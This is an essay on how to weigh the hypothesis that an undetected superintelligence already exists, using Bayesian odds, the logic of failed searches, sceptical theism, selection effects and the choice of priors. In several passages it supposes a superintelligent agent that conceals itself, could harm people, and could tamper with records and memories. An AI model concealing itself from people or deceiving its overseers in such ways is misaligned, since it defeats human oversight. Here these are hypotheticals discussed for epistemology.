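# Could a superintelligence exist undetected, and how should a hypothesis with no evidence be weighed?

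## What does it mean for a superintelligence to exist undetected?

A superintelligence is an agent that greatly outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task. Most writing on the subject concerns machines that people might build one day, but a smaller and odder literature is about whether such an agent already exists unnoticed. A hidden-agent hypothesis is any claim that a powerful agent exists and that nobody has observed it. No accepted observation supports one, so the subject belongs mostly to epistemology, the study of what people have good reason to believe. The difficulty is deciding how to treat an unsupported idea that would matter enormously if it were true.

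*Living in the shadow of superintelligence* is a short thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The person who started it noted that the forum regularly discussed superintelligences that could transform the universe, but had never systematically discussed whether humanity already lives in the domain of one. The poster asked what the possibilities are, what the probabilities are, and how they should affect our choices. One reader answered, "Endless, negligible, and not at all," and gave the arguments for atheism in general as the reasons.

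Others were less sure about the "not at all". One objected that if the world is a simulation, like the one in the film *The Matrix*, the simulation probably has much less computing power than the universe running it, and might contain bugs that its inhabitants could exploit. Another joked that the question was no use to mere mortals, though an aspiring superintelligence should give it a nanosecond. In the longest reply in the thread, a commenter responded that humans should give it at least half a second, and probably a lot more, because a powerful agent could have huge implications. It might reward prayer, or the number of paperclips a person makes each day. It might want to hurt people, or not care about them, or threaten their survival, or be something they could use. People would need evidence to tell these cases apart, and the commenter found none. The commenter therefore proposed carrying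 on as before, and returning to the idea on meeting improbable events with no apparent likely cause.

Nobody in the thread defended a number, and half the replies are jokes. But the participants disagreed about more than one thing, and we need some definitions to tell those disagreements apart.

### What counts as a superintelligence

The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a superintelligence as a cognitive system whose intellectual performance vastly exceeds that of any human across all relevant domains. It may be a machine or a living thing that people produce by genetic engineering or other modification. The *hyper intelligence* page of IEEE, the engineers' professional body, gives a widely cited version with the phrase "virtually all domains of interest", and explains that this excludes systems that beat humans only within a bounded set of tasks. A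 chess program that no human can defeat is therefore not a superintelligence if it can only play chess.

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, uses a stricter definition. Performance in every cognitive domain must be either strongly superhuman, meaning better than all humans by a significant margin, or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. Allowing optimal performance keeps trivial games from disqualifying a system. In noughts and crosses, for example, no mind can reliably beat a competent human, since correct play forces a draw.

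The working definition here uses the looser wording, "nearly every cognitive task". Unlike the others, it also specifies an *agent*, meaning something that acts to bring about goals. A system that only answered questions might satisfy the EA Forum's wording, but it could not by itself do most of what the LessWrong commenters worried about, because rewarding people, harming them and hiding from them all take action.

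### Undetected, undetectable, unrecognised

An agent is *undetected* if nobody has observed it so far, though somebody could, and *undetectable* if no observation open to us could reveal it. People easily shift from one to the other, often in the middle of an argument. For example, someone proposes a hidden agent and, when asked why no one has seen any sign of it, replies that a sufficiently clever agent would leave none. This reply changes the claim from an undetected agent, which a search could find, to an undetectable one.

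A third possibility is that people have seen a superintelligence and not understood what it was. Galileo recorded Neptune in his notebooks in the winter of 1612–13 but took it for a fixed star. Astronomers identified it as a planet in 1846, more than two centuries later.

A LessWrong commenter suggested that a superintelligence might be visible through conditions that always, or almost always, hold, since a superintelligence gets what it wants and its presence should show up that way. The commenter's example was "Maybe: the laws of physics." Another reader objected that this was hardly a goal with any relevance to human beings. A more serious problem is that any regularity could be the achieved goal of some agent, and it would look the same if no agent were involved. To recognise something as an agent's work, an observer needs a feature that would be surprising without the agent.

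The same thread offered a gentler version of the idea, comparing us to animals that live around humans. Some people clear animals' habitat to grow crops, and others campaign on the animals' behalf. An animal in a wildlife reserve can see the fence and the wardens without having any notion of a conservation policy. One reader suggested that a decent zoo might be what lions would want on reflection, and another that it might be what humans would want. The comparison gives no reason to think that anyone is keeping us, and the readers who made it didn't claim that it did. It does show how a much less capable creature could look straight at the evidence without recognizing it.

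More down-to-earth claims of this kind are that superintelligence is already here under another name. *is superintelligence here already*, an EA Forum post, points to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in three games without human intervention, and concludes that AI has already far surpassed human intelligence. It also raises a concern about corporations, as legal persons built around maximising profit. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* develops a similar idea about organisations in general, counting the information technology their members use as part of the organisation.

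These claims depend mostly on the definition. AlphaZero is not broad enough to qualify, because it plays only three games and the definition covers nearly every cognitive task. Organisations are a harder case, because a large firm can do many things that no single person can. But EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry, which follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, requires a group of smaller intellects to vastly outstrip *any current cognitive system* across many very general domains. On that wording, the organisations that already existed when Bostrom wrote are part of the baseline, so they cannot also surpass it. Someone may reject the wording and call a corporation superintelligent anyway, but that is a disagreement about terminology and does not imply that anything is hidden.

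### The kinds of hidden agent

The remaining agents fall into three broad kinds. The first is a machine built on Earth, deliberately or not, whose makers are either keeping it secret or don't know that it is superintelligent. A biologically enhanced human or group would belong here too, since it would also have makers and a history on this planet. The second is an agent from elsewhere in the universe, whether it stayed there or came here. The third is the maker of a simulated world, if what we take for the universe is a computation that someone else is running. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001) presents a well-known argument about this possibility.

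These kinds of agent need separate treatment, because a reason for doubting one may have no bearing on the others. An Earth-built machine needs hardware, electricity and people to make it, so the places to look for it are fairly ordinary. An agent from elsewhere obeys the same physics that we do but may be very far away. If it is so far away that no light from it can ever reach us, it is undetectable in the strict sense, but not mysterious. The maker of a simulation stands outside the physics we can study and need not be detectable from inside, although the exploitable bugs that one commenter mentioned are one way it could be. The commenter who proposed the filing system denied in a single sentence both that we live in the Matrix and that there is any superintelligence "out there in our universe", but each denial needs its own support.

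### Three questions that people run together

For each of these agents, a person can ask how likely it is to exist, whether the hypothesis is worth investigating, and whether it should change what anyone does. The LessWrong thread began with questions about probability and choices, but participants then argued mostly about attention, which is closer to the question of whether to investigate.

Whether a hypothesis is probable, whether it is worth investigating, and whether it is worth preparing for are separate questions. The number of grains of sand on a given beach is even with a probability of about one half, but counting them would not be worth the effort. A doctor may order a cheap test for a disease that the patient almost certainly does not have, because missing it would be terrible. A household that thinks a fire this year is very unlikely, and sees nothing to investigate, still buys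 insurance. These decisions depend on probability, but also on the time and money an inquiry would take, the chance that it would settle anything, and how much is at stake.

A negligible probability doesn't settle whether the hypothesis deserves any thought. The commenter who wanted to give it half a second's thought accepted the low probability but pointed to the stakes, since a hidden agent might do many different things to us or for us. The case for setting the hypothesis aside relied on a further claim, that without evidence we can't tell which of those things to prepare for. A person could accept the low probability and reject that claim, or think the probability is higher than negligible and still see nothing useful to do about it.

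### Odds and bits of evidence

The question of probability has a standard piece of mathematics, Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare two hypotheses. If one is four times as likely as the other, the odds are 4:1, and if no other possibility is open, its probability is 4/(4+1), or 80%. The rule itself is one multiplication:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The *prior* is the probability given to a hypothesis before counting the evidence in question, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. In symbols, as Soares (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, writes it for two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence e:

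P(H₁)/P(H₂) × P(e | H₁)/P(e | H₂) = P(H₁ | e)/P(H₂ | e)

where P(e | H₁) means the probability of seeing e if H₁ is true.

*Bayes' rule*, a lesson on Arbital, a site that explained mathematics to general readers, gives an everyday example. Two friends, Andrew and Betty, have promised that one of them will meet you at the airport. You have no idea which, so the prior odds are 1:1. They share a blue car and a red one, and Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to take the blue one. Betty is four times as likely as Andrew to honk at you, and twice as likely to be there when you arrive, since Andrew runs late. When you come out, a blue car is already waiting and the driver honks at you.

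| | Odds, Betty : Andrew | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before you look | 1 : 1 | 0 |
| The car is blue | 1 : 2 | −1 |
| It honks | 4 : 1 | +2 |
| It was already there | 2 : 1 | +1 |
| Result | 4 : 1 | +2 |

Multiplying down the middle column gives 8:2, which is 4:1, so the probability that Betty is at the wheel is 80%. The right-hand column shows the same calculation done by addition. A *bit of evidence* is evidence that doubles the odds of a hypothesis. Two bits multiply the odds by four, and ten bits multiply them by 1,024. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1:1, so it provides zero bits and leaves the odds unchanged.

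The bits add up like this only if the observations are independent, whether we suppose it is Betty or Andrew. If whoever took the blue car also tended to arrive early, colour and punctuality would give some of the same information, and counting both in full would count that information twice.

Bits are most useful for hypotheses that start out very improbable. Arbital gives the example of blood donors in China, about 1 in 100,000 of whom had HIV, according to a study it doesn't identify. The screening test came back positive for 99.7% of infected donors and 0.2% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 500:1, or nearly nine bits. That is strong evidence by ordinary standards, but the prior was about −17 bits, so a donor who tested positive still had odds of only about 1:200 of being infected. Similarly, a hypothesis that starts at −30 bits, roughly one chance in a billion, and gains five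 bits of evidence ends up at −25 bits, or about one chance in 34 million.

Rounded percentages hide large differences between small probabilities. One chance in a thousand and one in a billion both round to 0%, and both could be called "negligible", but they are about twenty bits of evidence apart. Evidence that raised the first to even odds would raise the second to only about one in a million. Two people in the LessWrong thread could have agreed that the probability was negligible and still differed greatly on how much evidence it would take to change their minds.

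No finite amount of evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, because it lies infinitely many bits below any positive probability. The commenter who wrote flatly that no superintelligence is out there also promised to reconsider the idea if the right sort of improbable event occurred. To keep that promise, the commenter must give the idea a probability above zero.

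## Does finding nothing count against it?

Observing a superintelligence would raise the odds that one exists, but it is less obvious how the lack of any observation should affect those odds. According to a popular slogan, absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used it in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. Anyone who believes in a hidden superintelligence can use it too.

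The slogan also has counterexamples, several of which appear in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011). The lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited recently. In "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes concludes from a dog's silence that the culprit was someone the dog knew. In both cases, the lack of evidence is a good reason to infer that something was absent.

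### Not looking and looking in vain

Part of the slogan's appeal comes from cases where nobody looked. If no one has tested a drug for harmful side effects, the lack of reported harm is no evidence that the drug is safe. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose analysis of the slogan is the starting point for much of this literature, sets such cases aside. Strevens (2008) does the same in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a commentary on Sober, using an example about fossils. An expedition sets out to dig for fossils of a form intermediate between two living species. It might have produced no fossils because it has not returned yet, or because its truck broke down on the way, and neither counts against the intermediate form. The interesting case is when the team completes its dig as planned and finds nothing.

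Stephens explains this with probabilities. If I never look for bear tracks, the chance that I see any is about zero whether or not a bear came. Not seeing them is then equally probable either way, so it provides zero bits of evidence.

Nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, but that reflects a few real searches, such as those astronomers have made of the sky, and a great deal of not looking. People can also notice some things without searching for them, as they would if an agent dismantled the Moon. How much finding nothing counts against a superintelligence therefore depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that people's observations so far, deliberate or not, would have revealed the agent if it existed.

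For the case where somebody looked, Sober relies on the law of likelihood, the principle that the likelihood ratio alone settles which of two hypotheses an observation favours, and how strongly. Let h be the hypothesis, e the event of finding the evidence, and ¬ mean "not". Then

P(e | h) > P(e | ¬h) if and only if P(¬e | h) < P(¬e | ¬h)

If finding something would support a hypothesis h, finding nothing must count against it, because the probabilities of success and failure add up to 1 both on h and on ¬h. So if success is more probable on h than on ¬h, failure must be less probable on h than on ¬h. Strevens suggests calling this the "risk principle", since any experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also risk disconfirming it. Someone who would treat a radio message as evidence of an alien intelligence must therefore treat silence, on a receiver that could have picked up the message,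 as at least a little evidence against one.

Taken literally, the slogan is false. Sober reads it charitably to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. Stephens also concludes that the slogan is false, provided three conditions hold. The reasoner must not already be certain of the hypothesis. The evidence they looked for must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. And they must take account of everything else they know.

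Stephens illustrates the last condition with a friend staying in the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks. With this friend around, clean snow is just as probable whether or not a bear has visited, so it is not evidence either way. A *concealment assumption*, the added claim that a hidden agent avoids observation, has the same effect. But Stephens's reasoner knows that the friend is there, whereas people who say that a superintelligence is hiding usually have no separate knowledge that it avoids observation.

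### How much a failed search counts

Stephens admits that this argument shows only in which direction a failed search should change our confidence, not by how much. To calculate the amount, we need the prior probability p that the agent exists and the detection probability d. We also assume that the search never gives a false alarm.

There are two ways to end up with a null result, a search that somebody carried out and that found nothing. Either the agent exists and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no agent, which has probability 1 − p. Together these come to 1 − pd. The posterior is the share of that total in which the agent exists:

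P(agent | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In terms of odds, a null result multiplies the odds of the agent by 1 − d. Here is what happens to someone who starts at 1%:

| Detection probability d | Probability after finding nothing | Bits against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 0.5% | 1 |
| 0.99 | about 0.01% | 6.6 |

The 1% starting probability is only an illustration, and how to choose one is a separate problem. The strength of the search does not depend on that choice. A search with d = 0.99 would also lower a starting probability of 50% to about 1%, so two people can agree on how strong the search was and still disagree about whether the agent exists.

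The slogan and its opposite are each right at one extreme. Stephens quotes the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, who holds that an argument from ignorance is sound if it includes the premise "if this were true, I would have evidence of it". In that case d = 1, and a null result takes the probability to zero. If the premise is instead "if this were true, I would *not* have evidence of it", d = 0 and the argument is worthless. In real searches, d is nearly always between 0 and 1, so a null result lowers the probability without taking it to zero.

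A null result is a little weaker as evidence if the search sometimes gives false alarms. If the search raises the alarm with probability f when there is no agent, a null result multiplies the odds that there is one by (1 − d)/(1 − f). When f equals d, the alarm is equally likely whether or not there is an agent, so a null result leaves the odds unchanged.

### The gardener and the dragon

So far d has been a single number, but "a superintelligence exists" covers many possible agents, some much easier to find than others. Suppose the 1% is split between an overt agent, which does nothing to avoid notice, and a concealed one. The overt agent has a probability of 0.9% and a detection probability of 0.9, while the concealed agent has a probability of 0.1% and a detection probability of 0.01. Suppose also that a search finds nothing.

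The weight on an overt agent falls to 0.9% × 0.1 = 0.09%, and the weight on a concealed agent falls to 0.1% × 0.99 = 0.099%. The weight on there being no agent stays at 99%. Dividing each of these by their total, 99.189%, gives the second row of the table. The third row shows the weights if a second, independent and equally good search also finds nothing.

| | Overt agent | Concealed agent | Either | Concealed agent's share |
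|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| After one null result | 0.09% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 52% |
| After two | 0.009% | 0.099% | 0.11% | 92% |

After one search, the probability that any agent exists is about a fifth of what it was before searching, and after two it is about a ninth. The probability of a concealed agent has barely changed, so it has gone from a small part of the total to nearly all of it. Further searches of the same kind will lower the total very little, because they can hardly detect a concealed agent.

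I think this explains much about how people argue over hidden agents. The best-known example is a parable in Flew's *Theology & Falsification* (1950), developed from a tale by the philosopher John Wisdom. Two explorers find a clearing in the jungle where flowers and weeds are growing. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch and see no one. In case the gardener is invisible, they put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but neither the fence nor the dogs detect anyone. The believer still insists there is a gardener, who is intangible, has no scent, makes no sound and doesn't feel electric shocks. The sceptic asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, "or even from no gardener at all".

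Each test ruled out the gardeners it could have detected. The watch ruled out visible gardeners, the fence those who can receive a shock, and the dogs those who have a smell. After each test, the believer retreated to a gardener that the test would have missed. The intangible, silent, scentless gardener that remains was only ever a small part of the original idea. It cannot be more probable than "there is a gardener of some kind", because any such gardener is also a gardener of some kind. The failed searches have added nothing in its favour, though the believer may well think it has passed every test.

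If the concealed agent were strictly undetectable (d = 0), however, its probability in the example above would rise slightly, from 0.1% to about 0.1008%. The remaining possibilities share the probability that the overt agent loses, in proportion to their own probabilities, so nearly all of it goes to "there is no agent". The odds between the undetectable agent and no agent stay the same, so concealment protects the hypothesis from disproof without supporting it.

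Flew drew a stronger conclusion than this. He argued that if a speaker would let nothing count against a statement, the statement denies nothing and so asserts nothing. He called protecting a claim in this way "death by a thousand qualifications". But an agent so far away that its light can never reach us is also undetectable, and it seems clear what it would mean for one to exist. We can accept that the elusive gardener is possible and still give his existence a very low probability. Flew's advice to ask, before anybody searches, what would count against the claim is still sound. If the believer says from the outset that the gardener has no scent, the dogs' silence doesn't count against his claim. If he adds this only after the search, the silence has usually counted against what he first claimed, even if he hasn't noticed.

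Sagan, in *The Dragon In My Garage*, tells a similar story. He claims to keep a fire-breathing dragon, but his visitor sees only a ladder, paint cans and an old tricycle. Sagan says the dragon is invisible. The visitor suggests putting flour on the floor to show its footprints, but the dragon floats. An infrared sensor won't work because the fire is heatless, and spray paint won't stick because the dragon has no body. Sagan calls claims that are immune to disproof "veridically worthless", or worthless as far as truth goes. Yet he imagines an open-minded visitor who puts the dragon "on hold", and adds that the present evidence is strongly against it.

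Those two remarks are consistent if they are about different dragons, though they seem to conflict because evidence can't be strongly against something that is immune to evidence. The tests are strong evidence against an ordinary dragon, which most people would have had in mind when they heard the claim, but they are no evidence against the bodiless one left at the end.

Sagan also says the visitor would change their mind if footprints appeared in the flour while someone watched, the infrared detector went off the scale, and the paint revealed a jagged crest in mid-air. He contrasts this with several dragon owners' reports of footprints that never appear in front of a sceptic, and with one enthusiast's burnt finger. People can fake footprints and burn their fingers in other ways, so this evidence is nearly as probable without a dragon as with one. Sagan advises tentatively rejecting the dragon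 hypothesis, staying open to new data, and wondering why so many apparently sane people share the belief.

### Who decides how well it hides?

The example assigned detection probabilities to the overt and concealed agents, but in practice somebody has to estimate them. Strevens thinks the slogan is really about this difficulty. He proposes reading the slogan as the claim that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence, where evidence is objective to the extent that investigators agree about the relevant likelihoods.

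Suppose the expedition finds an intermediate fossil. The probability of finding it would be zero if the form had never existed, so everyone will agree that the find is overwhelming evidence that the form existed, whatever they think about how often animals fossilize. Now suppose the expedition finds nothing. How much this counts against the form depends on the chance of finding no fossil if the form existed, which depends on where the animals lived, what ate them, how often their remains turned to stone and whether the team dug in the right place. Investigators who disagree about these matters will agree that the failure counts against the form, but not on how much. As Strevens points out, they then cannot tell whether the form probably never existed or whether they haven't looked hard enough.

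In the example of the two agents, the overall detection probability was an average weighted by how likely the agent was to be of each kind, which gave 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.81. Someone else might also start at 1% but think that a superintelligence would very probably hide, and so assign nine tenths of that 1% to the concealed kind. That person's average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.1. The same null result lowers the first person's probability from 1% to 0.19%, but the second person's only to 0.90%. They agree about how well the search would detect each kind of agent and disagree only about how likely a superintelligence would be to hide.

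This is worse than the problem with fossils. Palaeontologists can study how bones turn to stone and compare many thousands of known species, but no one has a sample of superintelligences from which to estimate how many hide. The other half of Strevens's contrast is also weaker here, because a fossil is nearly conclusive evidence, while a strange signal or an odd event may have a natural cause.

On the objective reading, a fruitless search is not scientific evidence against the existence of something unless the searchers have covered every place it could be. Strevens calls this a rather extreme doctrine and says he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it. The doctrine would be extreme in everyday life too, since a person who has looked in every room but one has a reason to think the cat is out, even if nobody can agree on how probable that is. For a hidden superintelligence, the more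 modest lesson is that anyone reporting a null result should state the assumptions behind it. "We found nothing, and we would probably have found an agent that did X" is more informative than "We found nothing", which leaves each reader to guess how likely the search was to detect one.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, raises a different objection to probabilistic accounts, which hold that absence of evidence counts when finding evidence is highly expected. He notes that scientists who study the deep past routinely argue from missing evidence, though their expectation of finding any is seldom high. He thinks the practice is justified because it gives researchers a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect the main hypothesis to what they should find.

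The formula above doesn't need a high expectation, since any d above zero makes finding nothing some evidence against the hypothesis, so Brewer's objection mainly affects versions with a threshold. His positive suggestion still seems useful. A failed search for a hidden agent can prompt people to ask whether such an agent would need energy, give off heat, or leave records, and some of those questions have answers. If the only auxiliary hypothesis is that the agent is too clever to be caught, there is nothing to investigate.

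### From "we see none" to "there is none"

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about a closely related inference, which also concerns a mind supposed to be much greater than ours. The problem of evil starts from suffering that seems to serve no purpose. In one standard case, a fawn burns to death in a forest fire, and nobody can think of a greater good that required it. William Rowe argued that there probably is no such good, and therefore probably no perfectly good and all-powerful God, because such a God would have prevented suffering that served no greater good.

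Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, answered with a condition on when such inferences are reasonable, which he called CORNEA, for "condition on reasonable epistemic access". In the simple version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, a person can reasonably believe p on the basis of q only if it is reasonable for them to believe that q would likely be different if p were different. Its example is a doctor who drops a needle, picks it up, looks it over and declares it free of germs. The needle would look the same with germs on it, so the doctor's inspection is no basis for the belief. Wykstra later used the name "noseeum", after a biting insect too small to see, for arguments from not seeing something to its not being there.

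Sceptical theists apply this condition to the fawn. They compare us to infants, who cannot evaluate their parents' plans for them. They argue that if God had a reason for permitting the suffering, we would probably not see it, so our failure to see one is not a good ground for thinking there is none. Neither the condition nor this use of it assumes that God exists, and some atheists could accept both.

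The dispute is about a detection probability, the chance that we would see God's reason for permitting the suffering if God existed. Rowe argued that if there is no God, it is certain that no good we know of justifies God in permitting the suffering. This is like a search that is sure to find nothing when there is nothing to find. He then argued that a loving God would at least tell us the reasons for our suffering, or comfort us if that were impossible, so our failure to see any reason is improbable if God exists. Sceptical theists reply that we can't say it is improbable, because God might also have a reason for silence that we can't see.

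Someone who believes in a hidden superintelligence could borrow this reply and say that it would be so far beyond us that we have no idea what traces it would leave. But if we cannot predict what a far greater mind would do, we cannot predict that it would hide. The assumption that it hides is a claim about its motives, and a person who pleads complete ignorance of those motives cannot consistently make it. Sceptical theists tend to be careful to avoid this inconsistency. Michael Bergmann, a leading sceptical theist, claims only that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are, not that we have reason to think they are unrepresentative.

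The main objection to this reasoning is that it justifies doubting much else. If a greater being might have unknown reasons for permitting anything, it might also have unknown reasons for deceiving us about anything, including whether the past happened or whether other people have minds. The sceptical theist needs to explain why ignorance of God's purposes undermines only the argument from evil. A superintelligence powerful enough to erase every trace of itself raises the same problem, because it could presumably also have tampered with the instruments, records and memories we rely on to learn about everything else, though few people who propose such an agent go on to distrust those sources.

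The philosopher Justin McBrayer objects to the condition itself, arguing that CORNEA would rule out a lot of ordinary inductive knowledge. If you post a letter in the morning, you might believe in the evening that the postman has collected it. You would have exactly the same memory of posting it if he had missed it, so your belief is unreasonable under the simple version of CORNEA, though it is obviously reasonable. Wykstra and Perrine reply in *Foundations of skeptical theism*, where they defend CORNEA against McBrayer's chief counterexample and distinguish it from a deeper principle that they call CORE.

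Conditional probabilities resolve the letter example quite easily. The simple condition covers only one situation, in which you posted the letter and the postman missed it. The likelihood ratio covers every way the letter could remain uncollected, including the many in which you left it on the kitchen table and have no memory of posting it. You are more likely to remember posting the letter if he collected it than if he did not, so your memory is evidence that he did.

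Under the probabilistic treatment, weak searches also provide some evidence. A search with a detection probability of 0.3 fails the simple condition, because it would probably find nothing even if the agent exists. Finding nothing still multiplies the odds that the agent exists by 0.7. Ten independent searches of that quality that all find nothing multiply the odds by about 0.028, lowering a 1% probability to about 0.03%. But if one trick lets the agent evade all ten, the searches are not independent, and together they provide no more evidence than a single search.

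### The net and the firing squad

Sometimes a method of observation guarantees its own result, which philosophers call an observation selection effect. Sober discusses an example that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington. You fish in a lake with a net whose holes are ten inches wide, and every fish you catch is more than ten inches long. This doesn't favour the hypothesis that all the fish in the lake are that long over the hypothesis that only half of them are, because the net would have caught only long fish in either case. With a finer net and a random catch of ten, all of them long, the result would have had a probability of 1 on the first hypothesis and 1/1,024 on the second, which is ten bits of evidence for the first.

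A hidden agent may produce a much more drastic selection effect. Someone might argue that no hostile superintelligence exists, since one would have killed us by now. A critic can respond that our survival is not evidence either way, because we could never have observed a world in which one had killed us. Anyone who checks whether humanity is still alive is bound to find that it is, just as anyone who uses the coarse net is bound to find only long fish.

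The usual reply is the philosopher John Leslie's story about a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. If there are ten marksmen and each misses by accident one time in ten, the chance that all ten miss by accident is one in ten billion. A bystander would conclude that the squad probably meant to miss. The prisoner knows everything the bystander knows, so it would be odd if he had to say instead that there is nothing to explain, because he could only wonder about it if he survived.

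The cases differ because the coarse net was going to come up full of long fish whichever hypothesis was true, while the prisoner's survival was not guaranteed. He couldn't have observed his own death, but it was possible, and much more likely than survival if the marksmen were trying to hit him.

I find this reply convincing for an agent that might have appeared during human history. People in 1900 could have asked how likely humanity was to survive until now if a hostile superintelligence were about to arrive. Suppose the answer was one chance in ten. Our survival then works like a null result with d = 0.9 and lowers a prior of 1% to about 0.1%. The reply is weaker for an agent older than our species, which could have prevented humans from ever evolving. In that case nobody existed beforehand who could have asked about their chances, as someone facing the rifles could. Philosophers still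 disagree about the same difficulty in the argument that someone designed the physical constants to permit life.

Even if the critic is right, the selection effect explains only the absence of observations that we could not have survived to make. A superintelligence could have broadcast radio messages or covered a nearby planet with machinery without killing anyone, and we would have been here to see it. Our survival is also no evidence against a superintelligence that has no interest in us, even if it counts against one that wants us dead.

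## Where does the starting probability come from?

For an agent that hides well, the posterior is almost the same as the prior. If a search had only a 1% chance of finding the agent, a null result lowers a starting probability of 1% to 0.99%, and a starting probability of one in a billion to just under one in a billion. Two people who begin with those figures differ by a factor of about ten million both before and after the search. To judge which of them is closer to the truth, we need some way of choosing a prior.

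### Why the answer isn't 50%

One way to set the starting probability is to use the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that we have no reason to tell apart. The agent either exists or it doesn't, so with no evidence each possibility gets one half. Catholic Answers' *The Cosmic Teapot* takes roughly this view of cases in which we really have no evidence for or against a thing's existence.

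If each possibility gets an equal probability, the chance that an agent exists depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, even when the evidence stays the same. With two options, "agent" and "no agent", the chance is 50%. Someone else could list a machine built on Earth, an agent from elsewhere, the maker of a simulation, and no agent at all. If at most one of these agents exists, four equal shares give a 75% chance that there is one. A sceptic could then split "no agent" into "there has never been one" and "there was one but it died out", which lowers the chance to 60%.

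Indifference also goes wrong when one claim implies another. Suppose we have no evidence and give 50% to "a superior agent exists somewhere" and 50% to "a superior agent exists on Earth". Any agent on Earth also exists somewhere, so the two figures leave zero probability that superior agents exist only elsewhere, even though we have no evidence against that.

*Plantinga's Pietistic Poppycock* (2019), a scornful blog post about the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's defence of belief in God, applies the point about division to religion. Many rival supernatural hypotheses compete with ordinary reality, so the choice is not between one god and no god at even odds. The first answer in *Living in the shadow of superintelligence* was that the possibilities are endless and the probabilities negligible. The first claim supports the second, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot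 add up to more than 1. At most a hundred of them can have a probability of 1% each, and if the list is endless, nearly everything on it must have a tiny probability.

Indifference does work in some cases. Hall (2014), in *Plantinga Interview*, quotes Plantinga's example of the number of stars. No one has good evidence that the number is even, but no one concludes that it is odd, and the right response is agnosticism. Plantinga thinks a lack of evidence for God would likewise support agnosticism at most, not atheism.

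A probability of one half is reasonable for an even number of stars because adding one star turns any even number into an odd one. Anyone whose guesses are spread smoothly over a vast range of numbers will therefore put about half of their confidence on even and half on odd. We have no similar way to pair each possible world that contains a hidden superintelligence with an equally plausible world that lacks one. According to a reply to Plantinga on Brewminate, the priors for an even or odd number of stars are very different from the priors for a god. That seems right, but we still need a reason for the prior we give a god.

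### Russell's teapot

The best-known argument for doubting claims that nobody can disprove comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1952 article "Is There a God?". He imagined claiming that a china teapot orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars and is too small for any telescope to reveal. Nobody could prove him wrong, but if he said that it was therefore presumptuous to doubt the teapot, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. The historian J. B. Bury made a similar point in 1913, using the example of someone who claimed that donkeys on a planet orbiting Sirius speak English and discuss eugenics.

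Russell's 1952 teapot argument was about the burden of proof. In 1958 he used the teapot to make a stronger claim, that nobody thinks its existence likely enough to matter in practice and that the Christian God is just as unlikely. Someone can accept that we have no duty to believe in an undisproved teapot without agreeing that the teapot is improbable. Similarly, the lack of proof that a hidden superintelligence exists is a good reason not to accept that one does, but it doesn't give us a starting probability.

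A burden of proof is a rule for conducting an argument. Catholic Answers places it on whoever is trying to convince someone else, so a believer trying to convert an atheist has it, and so does an atheist trying to convert a believer. Philosophy Now's *Where's The Evidence* argues that the atheist can't escape it with the common claim that "you can't prove a negative", on either of two readings of "prove". We can have excellent evidence that something is absent, even if we can't have a mathematical proof. For example, a bear would have left tracks in the snow, so finding none is good evidence that no bear was there.

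Who bears the burden of proof can also depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A criminal court may acquit someone who is probably guilty because it treats convicting an innocent person as the worse error, so its verdict is not an estimate of how likely guilt is. A person thinking alone about hidden superintelligences has no opponent who could bear the burden, so they still need a starting probability.

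The philosophers Eva and Hartmann collect everyday arguments that draw a conclusion from a lack of reasons. One person is an atheist because they have found no convincing argument for God. A lawyer believes a client is innocent because nobody has proved her guilty. Someone else leaves a fan on all night because they know of no reason to think it risky. Eva and Hartmann note that standard Bayesian epistemology has no established method for updating on the absence of relevant evidence.

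One way to make sense of such arguments is to treat the lack of a reason to believe something as evidence against it, just as a lack of tracks is evidence that no bear has passed. If fans left on overnight often caught fire, people would probably know about it, so the lack of reported fires is evidence that the fans are safe. The same reasoning counts against a superintelligence whose existence would have given somebody a good argument for it by now, but it does little against one that leaves no clues.

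### Which objections to the teapot carry over?

Plantinga objects that we have a great deal of evidence against the teapot. As far as we know, it could only have got there if some country with a space programme had launched it. No such country would waste resources on something so frivolous, and the launch would have been widely reported. Mark Sharlow, whose abstract appears in The Secular Frontier's *The End of the Teapot Argument for Atheism*, adds that this indirect evidence makes the teapot argument circular. If we reject the teapot because of what we know about teapots, that doesn't show that we should reject things merely because they lack evidence.

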